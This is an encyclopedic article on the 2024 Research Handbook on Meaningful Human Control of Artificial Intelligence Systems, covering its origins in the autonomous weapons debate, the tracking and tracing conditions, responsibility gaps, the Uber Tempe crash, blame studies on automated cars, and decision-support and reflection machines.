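# The Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems

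## The handbook, its editors and the idea of meaningful human control

The *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* collects sixteen chapters on how people can stay in charge of, and answerable for, machines that act with little direct supervision. The academic publisher Edward Elgar released the 372-page book on 19 July 2024. Meaningful human control, the concept the chapters share, is enough human control over an automated system that people can prevent harm and can fairly be held responsible for what the system does. The phrase comes from the debate over weapons. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since applied it to driving, medicine and decision-making software, and the handbook includes work from all three groups.

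Six scholars edited the book. Giulio Mecacci of Radboud University, Jeroen van den Hoven and Filippo Santoni de Sio work on the ethics of technology. Daniele Amoroso is a professor of international law at the University of Cagliari, David Abbink studies human-robot interaction, and Luciano Cavalcante Siebert studies responsible AI. Van den Hoven, Santoni de Sio, Abbink and Cavalcante Siebert were then at Delft University of Technology, where the book began as part of a research project. TU Delft's *Project 6* describes an earlier plan for the book, with publication expected in 2023. That plan included a fifth field of application, "emerging applications and artificial general intelligence", which the finished book lacks. Thirty-nine people wrote the chapters. Among the Delft editors, Cavalcante Siebert co-wrote two chapters besides the introduction, and Abbink co-wrote one. Catholijn Jonker,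 first author of chapter 11, also took part in the Delft project.

The handbook's editors offer a range of perspectives on meaningful human control. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) say they do not aim to unify the debate or defend one notion of the concept. Twelve of the chapters form a grid, covering the same four fields from the standpoint of each discipline.

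| Field | Philosophy and ethics (Part I) | Law and governance (Part II) | Design and engineering (Part III) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated mobility | 2. Sven Nyholm | 6. Giuseppe Contissa | 10. Simeon Calvert, Stig Johnsen, Ashwin George |
| Recommender and decision-support systems | 3. Pim Haselager, Giulio Mecacci | 7. Juliane Beck, Thomas Burri | 11. Catholijn Jonker, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, Pradeep Murukannaiah |
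| Cure and care | 4. Anco Peeters | 8. Susanne Beck, Simon Gerndt, David Samhammer, Peter Dabrock | 12. Fanny Ficuciello, Mohammad Hossein Hamedani, Guglielmo Tamburrini |
| Military | 5. S. Kate Devitt | 9. Marta Bo | 13. Jurriaan van Diggelen, Karel van den Bosch, Mark Neerincx, Marc Steen |

Part IV contains the remaining three chapters. In chapter 14, Ezio Di Nucci asks whether there can be too much control. In chapter 15, Ann Pendleton-Jullian writes about humans and AI evolving together. In chapter 16, Frank Flemisch and nine co-authors present a "bow-tie" model that ranges from a single operator to whole societies.

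Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London and the philosopher John Martin Fischer of the University of California, Riverside, endorsed the book for its launch. Schwarz praised its breadth, and Fischer called it outstanding. Their comments should be given only the weight of endorsements. Fischer is also connected to the editors' work, since the best-known account of meaningful human control, by two of the Delft editors, is based on a theory of responsibility he wrote with Mark Ravizza.

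### From weapons to civilian life

Abbink and colleagues give three reasons why people lose control over AI. Machines may act faster than a person can responsibly intervene. Many are opaque, even to their designers. And so many parties build, sell, regulate and use them that technical questions become mixed with questions about whose values should prevail. The editors add that giving up some control can also make people safer, since a self-driving car, for example, cannot drive drunk.

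The concept itself dates from a dispute about British policy on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. In March 2013 a defence minister promised the House of Lords that weapons would always remain under human control. A 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence, however, had described it as only a small technical step for an unmanned aircraft to fire on the strength of its own sensors, and had judged that this could be lawful. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by a British campaign group on weapons law, set the promise beside the note and found the policy confused. Someone always sets some parameters of a mission, so a bare promise of "human control" excludes almost nothing. The group therefore asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and listed minimum requirements:

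- The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the reasons why a particular object came up as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon.
- A person must start the attack by a positive act.
- Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, traces the phrase "human control" to a 2012 US defence directive and to arms-control experts, but credits Article 36 with adding "meaningful". Article 36 followed up with a briefing paper for the November 2013 meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty forum where states discuss autonomous weapons. By May 2014, many delegations there had welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion.

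A ban on autonomous weapons had been less well received. Abbink and colleagues say this was partly because a state could accept the new formula and still keep some autonomous functions in its weapons, provided people could control them. The formula was also easy to understand without technical training, which gave diplomats a common language. It let them avoid the old, intractable dispute over what "automation" and "autonomy" mean and discuss instead how much control people ought to have.

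Those advantages depend on the phrase being somewhat vague, and UNIDIR saw early that this caused problems. Once the phrase circulated without the words "over individual attacks", some took it to cover whole weapon systems and others only critical functions such as selecting a target. Some thought careful design and testing could provide the control without anyone approving each attack. UNIDIR therefore called the concept an approach to the discussion, not a solution, though it also pointed out that the laws of war already use undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering".

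Early advocates of meaningful human control were clear that a person who presses a button only because a computer prompts them to is not in control. Article 36 (2015) put this to British members of parliament, and Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, made it one of the idea's two premises. The other is that force applied by a machine without any human control is broadly unacceptable. The person pressing the button causes the shot, but may know nothing about the target beyond what the screen shows, have no realistic option except to comply, and be unable to judge when the machine is likely to be wrong. It would be unfair to blame such a person for a mistake, and their pressing the button would have done nothing to prevent it.

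The same thing can happen to a driver or a doctor. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that traffic accidents, medical practice and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. They proposed meaningful human control as a general aim for the design of robots and AI, and offered a theory of what makes control meaningful, which the diplomatic debate had lacked.

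### Tracking and tracing

The theory starts from the old free-will problem of whether people can be responsible for their actions if outside causes shape everything they do. Fischer and Ravizza argued in 1998 that they can, provided they have "guidance control" over the action, which has two parts. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons. In a sufficiently wide range of circumstances, it must lead the person to recognise strong reasons to act otherwise and to act on them. An agoraphobic person who knows they ought to help someone in danger outside but cannot leave the house fails this test. Second, the process must be the person's own, in the sense that they have taken responsibility for it. For example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows what sort of procedure that is, so they cannot blame the coin afterwards.

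Fischer and Ravizza were describing a process inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend that process to include the machine a person acts through and the other people who made or run it. Each part of guidance control then becomes a condition on this larger system.

The tracking condition requires that a system's behaviour respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. "Tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose a commander relies on a sensor to learn whether children are near a target. The sensor tracks that fact if it would report children when they are there, and only then. A system can have a good record without tracking the right facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies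 very well, until researchers found that it was responding to the snow behind most of the wolves and would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. Meaningful human control requires the system to follow the morally important facts and to change its behaviour when people's reasons change.

The tracing condition requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own moral role in it. Philosophers of responsibility use tracing to explain why a drunk driver who cannot steer properly at the moment of the crash is still responsible, because of the earlier decision to drink. With complex machines, the responsible person may be someone other than the operator, such as an engineer or an inspector. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while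 the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. Tracing fails in this case because no one understands both the weapon and their own moral role in its use.

Neither condition requires operational control, which is direct, moment-to-moment control such as steering or braking. A person can have meaningful control from far away or lack it while at the wheel. The theory appeals to engineers mainly because it spares them from choosing between autonomy and responsibility.

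The theory's weakness is that it does not settle whose reasons are the "relevant" ones for a system to follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people who accept the tracking condition may still disagree, on moral grounds, about whether a given system meets it. In one of their examples, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and it does what the commander wants. They judge that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it tracks the commander's (bad) reasons and the crime can be traced directly to the commander. This fits their view that control is necessary but not sufficient for good conduct. But if the relevant reasons were those of the society that wrote the laws of war, the same weapon would fail the tracking condition.

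### Whose reasons, and how far away

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) places the reasons a system might respond to on a continuous scale. The scale draws on John Michon's standard model from traffic psychology, which divides driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvres and operational control. It also uses a distinction from the philosophy of action between intentions that accompany an act and more distant plans. Proximal reasons, such as a driver's wish to turn, are at the end closest to the system's immediate action. Distal reasons, such as a society's traffic policy, are at the other end, and a driver's plan to get home lies between them.

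Distance on the scale depends partly on time and partly on complexity. The plan to go home contains many small intentions to brake and turn, and affects the car only through them. The order of the reasons matters more than the time that passes. A rover on Mars may receive a command to steer away from a crater some 14 minutes after someone on Earth gives it, but that command is still the most proximal reason. The scale also helps to identify people, since proximal reasons usually belong to drivers and users, and distal ones to designers, lawmakers or a society at large. Calvert, Johnsen and George use the idea of proximity in their framework for vehicles in chapter 10.

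Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the scale to a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla running on its driver-assistance system hit a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. Judged by proximal reasons alone, the car was under control, because it would have slowed if the driver had braked. But the driver wanted both to leave the driving to the car and to arrive alive, and those wishes had come into conflict. Nobody had designed the car to respond to that conflict, for example by slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane once the driver ignored its warnings. On their analysis, a car can respond to every pedal input and still fail the tracking condition.

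The scale sorts reasons without ranking them. It can show that a driver's hurry conflicts with a city's speed policy, but which should take priority remains a moral and political decision.

### Responsibility gaps and the law

The theory is meant to prevent responsibility gaps, situations in which an automated system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004 for machines that learn, because their makers cannot fully predict them and people are normally responsible only for what they can foresee and control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that this was one of at least four problems, some of which arise even with machines that do not learn.

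The gap Matthias described is the culpability gap. It arises, for example, when someone could have avoided a road crash, but the driver, the carmaker and the software supplier each have a good excuse. Large bureaucracies produced such cases long before AI, and opaque software adds new ones. The moral accountability gap concerns explanation. A doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis. The public accountability gap is the political counterpart, and arises when a government agency uses a private firm's system and citizens cannot get an explanation of a decision about them. The active responsibility gap exists before any harm occurs, when the people who design or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm it may do, as when engineers and managers look only at its technical benefits.

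Only the first of these exactly fits the usual definition of a responsibility gap, and the distinction affects the remedy. A new liability rule may secure compensation for a victim without helping the doctor explain anything or making an engineer more careful.

In law, control often brings duties and liabilities. In international criminal law, for instance, superiors can be held responsible for crimes committed by subordinates under their control. Abbink and colleagues distinguish forward-looking responsibility, a duty to prevent harm, from backward-looking responsibility, which means answering for a wrong afterwards. They find the forward-looking kind in the human oversight requirement of the EU AI Act. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who describe three roles for human control over weapons, call control in its backward-looking role an "accountability attractor".

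The editors reject the idea that legislators could close every gap by decree, naming the driver or the commander as the person in control. They argue that a person must have control by some independent standard before the law can justly blame them, since otherwise a court would be calling someone "in control" merely to have someone to punish. Legal principles may still help to choose the standard for a new field, though the standards differ between areas of law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of civil liability need only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A company may therefore owe compensation for a harm over which nobody had the kind of control that a crime requires.

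### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a street outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Abbink and colleagues use the case to show that the problem of control already exists.

The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*, but the system kept changing how it classified her. Uber had not programmed it to recognise and react to jaywalkers, as Fortune (2019) reported from the investigators' documents. By design, its braking also could not avoid an imminent collision, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). Volvo's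 own collision warning and emergency braking might have served as a backup, but ETSC's *"Inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019) notes that they were inactive while Uber's system was driving.

The operator was looking down towards her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that she looked back at the road about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, at 39 miles per hour. The board voted 3-0 that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through poor assessment of safety risks, weak oversight of operators and inadequate measures against the complacency that automation can cause. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe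 of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company. Abbink and colleagues report, however, that the court case found only the operator liable, and they suggest that the Arizona regulator arguably bears some responsibility too.

The case fairly clearly fails the tracking condition. The car may well have responded to the operator's proximal reasons, and if she had braked in time, Herzberg would probably have lived. But it did not respond to a more distal reason shared by nearly everyone involved, that a car should not run down a person crossing the road. Uber relied almost entirely on the operator's attention to prevent this, and had no adequate means of noticing when her attention failed.

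Tracing is harder to judge. Like the drunk driver, the operator could do almost nothing by the last second, but she had chosen earlier to look at her phone, so some of the blame leads back to her. It is less certain that she understood how little the car would do without her. Her task was also one that people do badly. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, cites research that even short periods of monitoring a highly automated vehicle reduce vigilance and slow reactions. It describes it as surprising that the NTSB accepted this and still named her inattention as the probable cause. People at Uber were in a better position to know the limits of the software and of its operators. If one of them also recognised their own responsibility for what the car might do, the tracing condition was met, but that person was not convicted. If none did, Uber had put a car on a public road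 with an active responsibility gap, and convicting the operator did not close it.

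## Automated vehicles and the larger systems around them

Most cars with automated driving features still need a person in the driver's seat. SAE, an engineering standards body, grades such cars from level 0 to level 5. At level 2 the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch it constantly and intervene when necessary. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) explains that at level 3 the person no longer counts as driving but must resume when the car signals them to. At levels 4 and 5 the person no longer has to be ready to take over.

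At levels 2 and 3, therefore, a person may be responsible for a car that they cannot take over in time. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024), chapter 10 of the handbook, cites research in which drivers needed between 2 and 26 seconds to take back control. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 56 metres in 2 seconds and about 720 metres in 26. These handovers were not emergencies, so the longest times may partly reflect drivers who saw no need to hurry. Even so, the range is too wide for a designer to rely on a typical driver's takeover time.

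### Who gets the blame

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether the public makes allowance for this difficulty. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and randomly gave each one of five short stories. In every story, a partly automated car drives well for a long time, then meets an unfamiliar situation and signals the driver to take over at once. The driver fails to, and the car crashes. The stories differ only in the driver's attention. In one, the driver watches the road throughout. In the other four, the driver's attention lapses, briefly or for longer, either because the driver chooses to use the entertainment screen or because their mind wanders. Participants rated how aware and how able the driver was, and then how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were, on scales from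 0 to 100.

Participants understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the situation and less able to avoid the crash, but this made no measurable difference to how much they blamed the driver. They blamed distracted drivers somewhat more than attentive ones, and blamed a daydreaming driver about as much as one who had chosen to read the news. They rated the car's blame about 65 points lower than the driver's, and the manufacturer's about 56 points lower. They did not blame the car or the manufacturer more when the driver was less able to act.

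Beckers and colleagues call this unreasonable because they hold that a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the outcome. Many participants argued that the driver had chosen to use such a car, should have known that it could fail and had not supervised it properly. As with the drunk driver, they based the blame on an earlier choice. This argument is convincing for a driver who picks up a news article, but less so for one who daydreams, since nobody decides to daydream and the monotony of supervising a car encourages it.

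The experiment probably measured several kinds of responsibility at once, because the researchers deliberately used the word in a broad sense that covered legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. A participant who gave the driver 90 points may have meant only that watching the road was the driver's job. Most participants also had little experience with partly automated cars, as 137 never drove one and 64 rarely did. The researchers did not tell participants how badly people supervise automation, and it is unknown whether that information would have changed their answers.

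### Control and liability in traffic law

Whether such a driver is in control depends on what control is, the subject of Sven Nyholm's chapter 2. Abbink and colleagues describe the chapter as a broad discussion of the nature of control that expands one of the leading theories of meaningful human control. They group it with the chapters about society as a whole, not individual operators. This fits Nyholm's earlier work, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues place among the attempts to deal with responsibility gaps by examining people's new roles in systems that include AI.

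Traffic law has traditionally used a narrower idea of control. The 1949 Geneva and 1968 Vienna conventions on road traffic treat it as one operator's ability to steer the vehicle directly. In chapter 6, *Legal and governance perspectives on meaningful human control*, Contissa (2024) starts from the Vienna Convention, with its recent amendments on automated vehicles, and from the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. Contissa asks which driving tasks fall to people and which to the technology, works out from this who should be liable, and then brings in meaningful human control. The chapter ends with legal and technical remedies for the problems this allocation creates. According to Abbink and colleagues, the aim is to give both the duty to prevent harm and liability for harm a firm legal basis.

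Basing liability on tasks is attractive because liability can then shift as work moves from driver to machine. But the result is only as fair as the division of tasks. Manufacturers' terms of use commonly require drivers to stay vigilant and take over at any moment. If a court accepted that as the driver's task without asking whether anyone could perform it, it would reach the same verdict as the participants in the blame experiment. Meaningful human control adds the question of whether the person given the task could carry it out.

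### Lessons from aircraft, ships and metros

Calvert and colleagues look for answers in forms of transport that adopted automation earlier. Commercial aviation has about one accident per million flights, which they attribute partly to the industry having automated in small steps and together with pilots, with systematic incident reporting, training and support from control centres. The two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, happened when this practice broke down. Faulty sensors fed wrong data to a new automatic control system that the pilots did not know Boeing had installed. Unmanned aircraft, which developed largely outside the regular aviation industry, have had roughly a hundred times the accident rate of piloted general aircraft, mainly because of poorly designed controls and displays.

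Operators of dynamic positioning systems, which hold a ship in place automatically, mostly watch the system and described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic". When something went wrong, many alarms sounded at once and the operators could not see at a glance what was happening. A review of 100 shipping accidents suggested that ships without crews would run aground less often, but with worse consequences because nobody would be on board to respond.

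Driverless metros have the best record. By 2018 there were 64 of them in 42 cities, and Calvert and colleagues know of no major accident caused primarily by a failure of the automation. Metro builders achieved this mainly by simplifying the surroundings. They separated the tracks from people and other traffic, put doors along the platforms and arranged for continuous monitoring from control rooms. Simplifying the surroundings is the hardest lesson to apply to cars, which share the street with cyclists and pedestrians. The lessons about incident reporting, readable displays and backup from a control centre are easier to apply.

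The chapter's road figures are now out of date. Google's test cars had three police-reportable crashes in 2.2 million kilometres in California between 2009 and 2015, about a third of the rate for human drivers in the same area. With so few crashes, one or two more would have changed the comparison considerably. In 2016, drivers at Waymo, the successor to Google's car project, had to take over about once every 5,000 miles. Uber's drivers had to take over about once a mile in March 2017, a year before the Tempe crash. Waymo's lower rate also creates a problem, because a driver who has had nothing to do for 5,000 miles is poorly prepared to act.

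More recent data also point to inattention. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers crashes between January 2015 and August 2025. Distracted driving contributed to 28.7% of the crashes involving cars with low-level automation, compared with 9.8% for other motor vehicles. Speeding (24.0% versus 13.1%) and fatigue (18.5% versus 12.1%) were also more common. The figures are consistent with the worry that automation makes drivers careless, but they cannot confirm it, because journalists may look harder for distraction when a car has automated features, and the percentages do not show how often such cars crash per kilometre driven.

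### Reasons built into cars and roads

Calvert and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that designers have to consider the whole traffic system. They therefore extend the scale of proximal and distal reasons, which covered only people, to vehicles and infrastructure, and call the result the integrated system proximity framework. The design of a car or road can embody the reasons of the people who made or regulated it, although the car or road has no reasons of its own.

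| Part of the system | Distal end | Proximal end | What exerts control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Society's norms and policies | A driver's immediate intentions | Policymakers, designers, drivers |
| Vehicle | Vehicle law and the conditions for which the car was designed | The goals and limits in its control software | Automated driving system, driver assistance, messages from other vehicles |
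| Infrastructure | Road design and standards for supporting automated cars | The goals and limits in digital traffic systems | Traffic management centres, signals, signs and road markings |

The framework covers both conditions of meaningful human control, tracing and tracking. For tracing, a designer looks for people who understand the system and can influence each part of it, such as a policymaker who shapes vehicle law or a driver who steers. For tracking, the designer checks whether each part follows the human reasons that should govern it. Calvert and colleagues admit that the exact position of some items on the scale is debatable, but say that little depends on it.

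They express the aim for a vehicle's designers in a short formula:

Reasons(vehicle) → Reasons(human) + b

The reasons built into the car's automated driving system should approximate human reasons, with a safety buffer *b* to allow for any mismatch. The buffer could be extra time for handing over control, or a request that the driver confirm a manoeuvre. For example, if designers expect most drivers to need ten seconds to take over, they might make the car warn them fifteen seconds ahead.

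The formula cannot be computed. It has no unit for reasons, so they cannot be added to warning time measured in seconds, and it has no rule for combining the reasons of different people, such as a hurried driver and a nervous cyclist. It describes a design aim, and is useful mainly as a reminder that designers will misjudge what people want and should leave a margin for error.

### How control improves after a near miss

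A car's design and its driver's habits both change over time, so Calvert and colleagues add a diagram of how control can improve. Implicit proximal updating is learning on the road, by the driver or the car's software. Explicit distal updating is a deliberate change from outside, such as a software update from the manufacturer or a training course that a regulator requires. The other two combinations matter less for design. A driver might temporarily switch on a speed limiter, or a road authority might improve control by accident when it rebuilds a junction.

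Suppose an automated car is following another vehicle closely when that vehicle brakes hard, and the two almost collide. The driver may become more alert in similar traffic and keep a greater distance. If the driving software can learn from experience, it may also start to leave more room. Nobody ordered either change, so both are examples of implicit proximal updating.

The same event can also lead to explicit distal updating. If the manufacturer receives a record of the near miss, its engineers may find that the software generally follows other vehicles too closely and send a correction to every car of that model. If they do nothing, public concern may grow until a regulator investigates and compels a change. Distal updating is slower, but it protects people who weren't involved in the near miss.

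Neither process is certain to work. A driver who escapes a collision may conclude that the car copes well in emergencies and pay even less attention next time. The manufacturer and the regulator can act only on what they hear about, and they may never hear about a near miss, because it leaves no wreck for the police to examine. The aviation practice of reporting every incident, not only accidents, would therefore matter at least as much on the road.

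### Three cases from practice

Calvert and colleagues apply the diagram to recent changes in the car industry. At the end of 2020 Tesla began to allow video games on the central screen of moving cars. The company said only passengers should play, but nothing stopped drivers. In late 2021 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation covering more than half a million cars, and Tesla disabled the feature within about a week. In the same year Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television and internet pages during driving, reported the problem and recalled the cars. Both companies made an explicit distal update, Mercedes-Benz on its own initiative and Tesla under pressure from the media and the regulator. The updates removed a distraction but did not address the boredom that makes drivers look for distractions.

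Training could improve drivers' knowledge of automated cars. In one experiment, drivers who had only read the operating manual took almost ten times as long to give the road their full attention as drivers with specific training on automated cars. General Motors has applied for a patent on a car that would train its driver during ordinary trips and adjust to the driver's skill. Until formal training exists, Calvert and colleagues suggest a short course and a mock exam for new owners. Training would strengthen tracing because more drivers would understand the car's limits and their own role, but it would do little for a trained driver who has stopped paying attention.

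Calvert and colleagues' last case is software that learns to drive from experience. Engineers usually train it towards a narrow, measurable goal, such as recognising a certain share of objects correctly. The software can meet that goal and still misread a lorry crossing the road, with results nobody wanted. Calvert and colleagues recommend building human reasons into the goals and making sure those reasons carry through from perception to planning and steering, but they do not show how to write such a goal.

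They also ask regulators to require manufacturers to check for meaningful human control. The cases do not yet support that request, because they show that the diagram can describe changes the industry has already made, largely without the concept, but not that a manufacturer using the diagram would have prevented the problems.

### Organisations and societies

According to Abbink and colleagues, Flemisch and colleagues sketch a cybernetic model, one based on feedback and control, in Chapter 16. The model begins with one person and one AI system and expands to systems of systems, organisations, societies and the global environment. A bow-tie diagram shows how meaningful human control relates to neighbouring concepts across these levels, so that designers can balance an operator's local view against a society's global view.

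A designer could use such a map to check whether a remedy addresses the problem at the right level. If test drivers keep missing handover requests, the cause may be a quiet alarm, but it may also be a company that schedules long solitary shifts or a regulator that never asks about them. A louder alarm would fix only the first of these problems. The designer would still have to investigate each case to find out which level is at fault.

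In chapter 15, Pendleton-Jullian questions the usual plan of giving people and machines the tasks that each does best. Abbink and colleagues report that such a clean division of tasks may be unachievable, and that the chapter instead explores coevolution, in which people and AI keep adapting to each other. The chapter also offers a framework for "worldbuilding", in which participants ask "what if" questions and construct a provisional world detailed and coherent enough to guide the design of future systems.

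A carmaker might ask what would happen to a town where most people had not driven by hand for ten years. It could consider who would be able to take over in a snowstorm, and whether pedestrians would step into the road because they expected every car to stop. The answers would be guesses, but they could reveal a need, such as regular driving practice or a remote control centre, while it was still cheap to meet. Worldbuilding therefore suits problems with no accident record, while the bow-tie model can also help with systems already in use.

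### Later attempts to apply the concept

Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, report on a workshop with 11 experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government. The experts agreed on eight problems:

- Drivers often lack meaningful control at levels 2 and 3, and sometimes do not know which mode the car is in.
- Automated cars may cause new types of accident, because human drivers do not expect such cautious and rule-bound driving.
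- Manufacturers overstate what their systems can do.
- Driving tests do not prepare people to supervise automation.
- Cars have too few backups for when the human fails.
- The division of responsibility between driver and automation is unclear.
- Regulations are vague, and regulators interpret them differently.
- Competition pushes products onto the market faster than rules can follow.

They proposed three responses. Companies, researchers and governments should form groups to learn from one another, preferably around a specific use such as trucking. Drivers should undergo continuing assessment instead of taking a single test when they are young. Authorities should certify software updates as well as new vehicles, since an update can suddenly change how a car behaves.

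This was a structured discussion, not an experiment. The organisers opened it with a presentation on meaningful human control, so the participants' agreement that the concept is essential carries little weight. Calvert and Zgonnikov acknowledge that people can recognise all these problems without the concept. They argue that its advantage is that it connects technology, human ability and social values, which other approaches cover less fully.

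*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) extends the vehicle framework to autonomous systems of any kind. It derives nine principles from earlier work on weapons, driving and healthcare and from related concepts. Several restate existing theory, including tracking, tracing and the distinction between proximal and distal influence. Under others, designers should treat the system as a whole, involve many stakeholders, define how person and machine share control, and use meaningful human control both to design systems and to evaluate them. Another principle is updating. The clearest addition to earlier theory is redundancy, which might mean having a remote supervisor who can step in when both the user and the machine fail.

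Calvert also explains how to draw a control diagram for a new system. The designer identifies the system's parts, lists the people and machines close to its operation, then those further away, and finally checks tracing and tracking. Tracing fits the method well, since a diagram can show who influences what. Tracking is harder, as Calvert concedes, because someone must still define the relevant human reasons for each system and test whether the machine follows them.

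For a doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) interviewed experts on automated vehicles and found that several reasons usually apply to a manoeuvre at once and that their importance depends on the situation. The main example was overtaking a cyclist. Suryana then translated such reasons into a form that software can use. An added layer scores each path the car could take against the reasons of the people involved, combines the scores, balances the people's interests and selects a path. It works alongside existing driving software, so engineers do not have to replace the controller.

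This method goes well beyond the formula in chapter 10, because a computer can carry it out. To use it, someone must also make the choice that the reasons scale left open, in this case how much the driver's interests should count against the cyclist's. The software cannot make that choice, but the method allows a regulator or a critic to inspect it.

The dissertation also examines whether meaningful human control can be measured in use. Studies of people who drive with Tesla's partly automated features connect their experiences of safety, trust, responsibility and readiness to intervene to the tracking and tracing conditions. In a separate driving-simulator experiment, Suryana compared people's own sense of control with their recorded behaviour. The recordings captured some aspects of tracking in particular encounters but could not establish tracing, since a record that a driver braked does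 not show whether the driver understood the car's limits or accepted responsibility for it.

Suryana offered for debate at the defence the proposition that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, the calm and comfort that carmakers sell would weaken the vigilance their cars depend on. Another of the propositions was that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

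## Decision support, care and surgery

A decision-support system recommends or informs a decision that a person formally makes. US courts, for example, use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and Spanish police use it to assess the risk of repeated gender-based violence. Doctors, judges and personnel managers who use AI this way face much the same problem as the driver of a partly automated car. If they are tired or busy, and have seen the system get most cases right, they may start to approve its recommendations without thinking about them.

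Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a hypothetical manager, Herbert, who rejects a job applicant because his company's accredited hiring software recommended it. Herbert has good reason to trust the software, but it discriminates against Black women, and the applicant is one. Kozlovski separates three senses in which Herbert might be responsible: he might deserve blame, he might be able to explain the decision, or the decision might express his values. None applies, because Herbert did not know he was discriminating, cannot say why the software advised as it did and does not share its bias. There is therefore a responsibility gap, even though a named person made the decision. This conclusion depends on Herbert's trust being justified. He would be much harder to excuse if rejected applicants had been complaining for months.

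Chapter 3 of the handbook, by Pim Haselager and Giulio Mecacci, is about this kind of overreliance. According to Abbink and colleagues, Haselager and Mecacci argue that relying too much on a decision-support system dilutes the user's control and responsibility, and that paying attention to the organisation around the system might help.

### A machine that asks questions

The chapter's title refers to "reflection machines", an idea Haselager had already developed with other co-authors. In *Reflection Machines*, Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023) propose a second system, alongside the decision-support system, that questions the user about a planned decision and makes no recommendation. They describe the decision-support system as thinking "for" the human and the reflection machine as thinking "against" them. Its questions can draw on the weakest evidence for the planned decision,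 the strongest evidence for an alternative, or a missing test that might have changed the recommendation.

One example comes from a Dutch clinic that uses software to match patients with chronic low back pain to treatments. A 40-year-old man has had pain for over a year, takes morphine and cannot work. The pain spreads to both legs after he walks 500 metres and eases when he rests. He tends to lean forward and finds walking downhill harder than uphill. The software estimates his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, so the surgeon sends him to a programme of physical and psychological treatment, which does not relieve the pain. A physiotherapist there then wonders whether he has spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirms it, and three months after surgery he has no symptoms.

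A reflection machine might have asked the surgeon the physiotherapist's question at the start, but only if it contained the relevant medical knowledge. Haselager and colleagues say that decision-support systems perform poorly on less familiar conditions for which there is little data. A reflection machine trained on the same records as such a system could easily miss the same diagnosis.

Surgeons rated the software as very helpful, though most knew it could encourage tunnel vision. Haselager and colleagues expect that patients whom the software steers away from surgery will see physician assistants, who know less about when surgery is appropriate. It is hard for these patients to get back to a surgeon, and asking the surgeon a well-timed question does not help if the surgeon never sees them.

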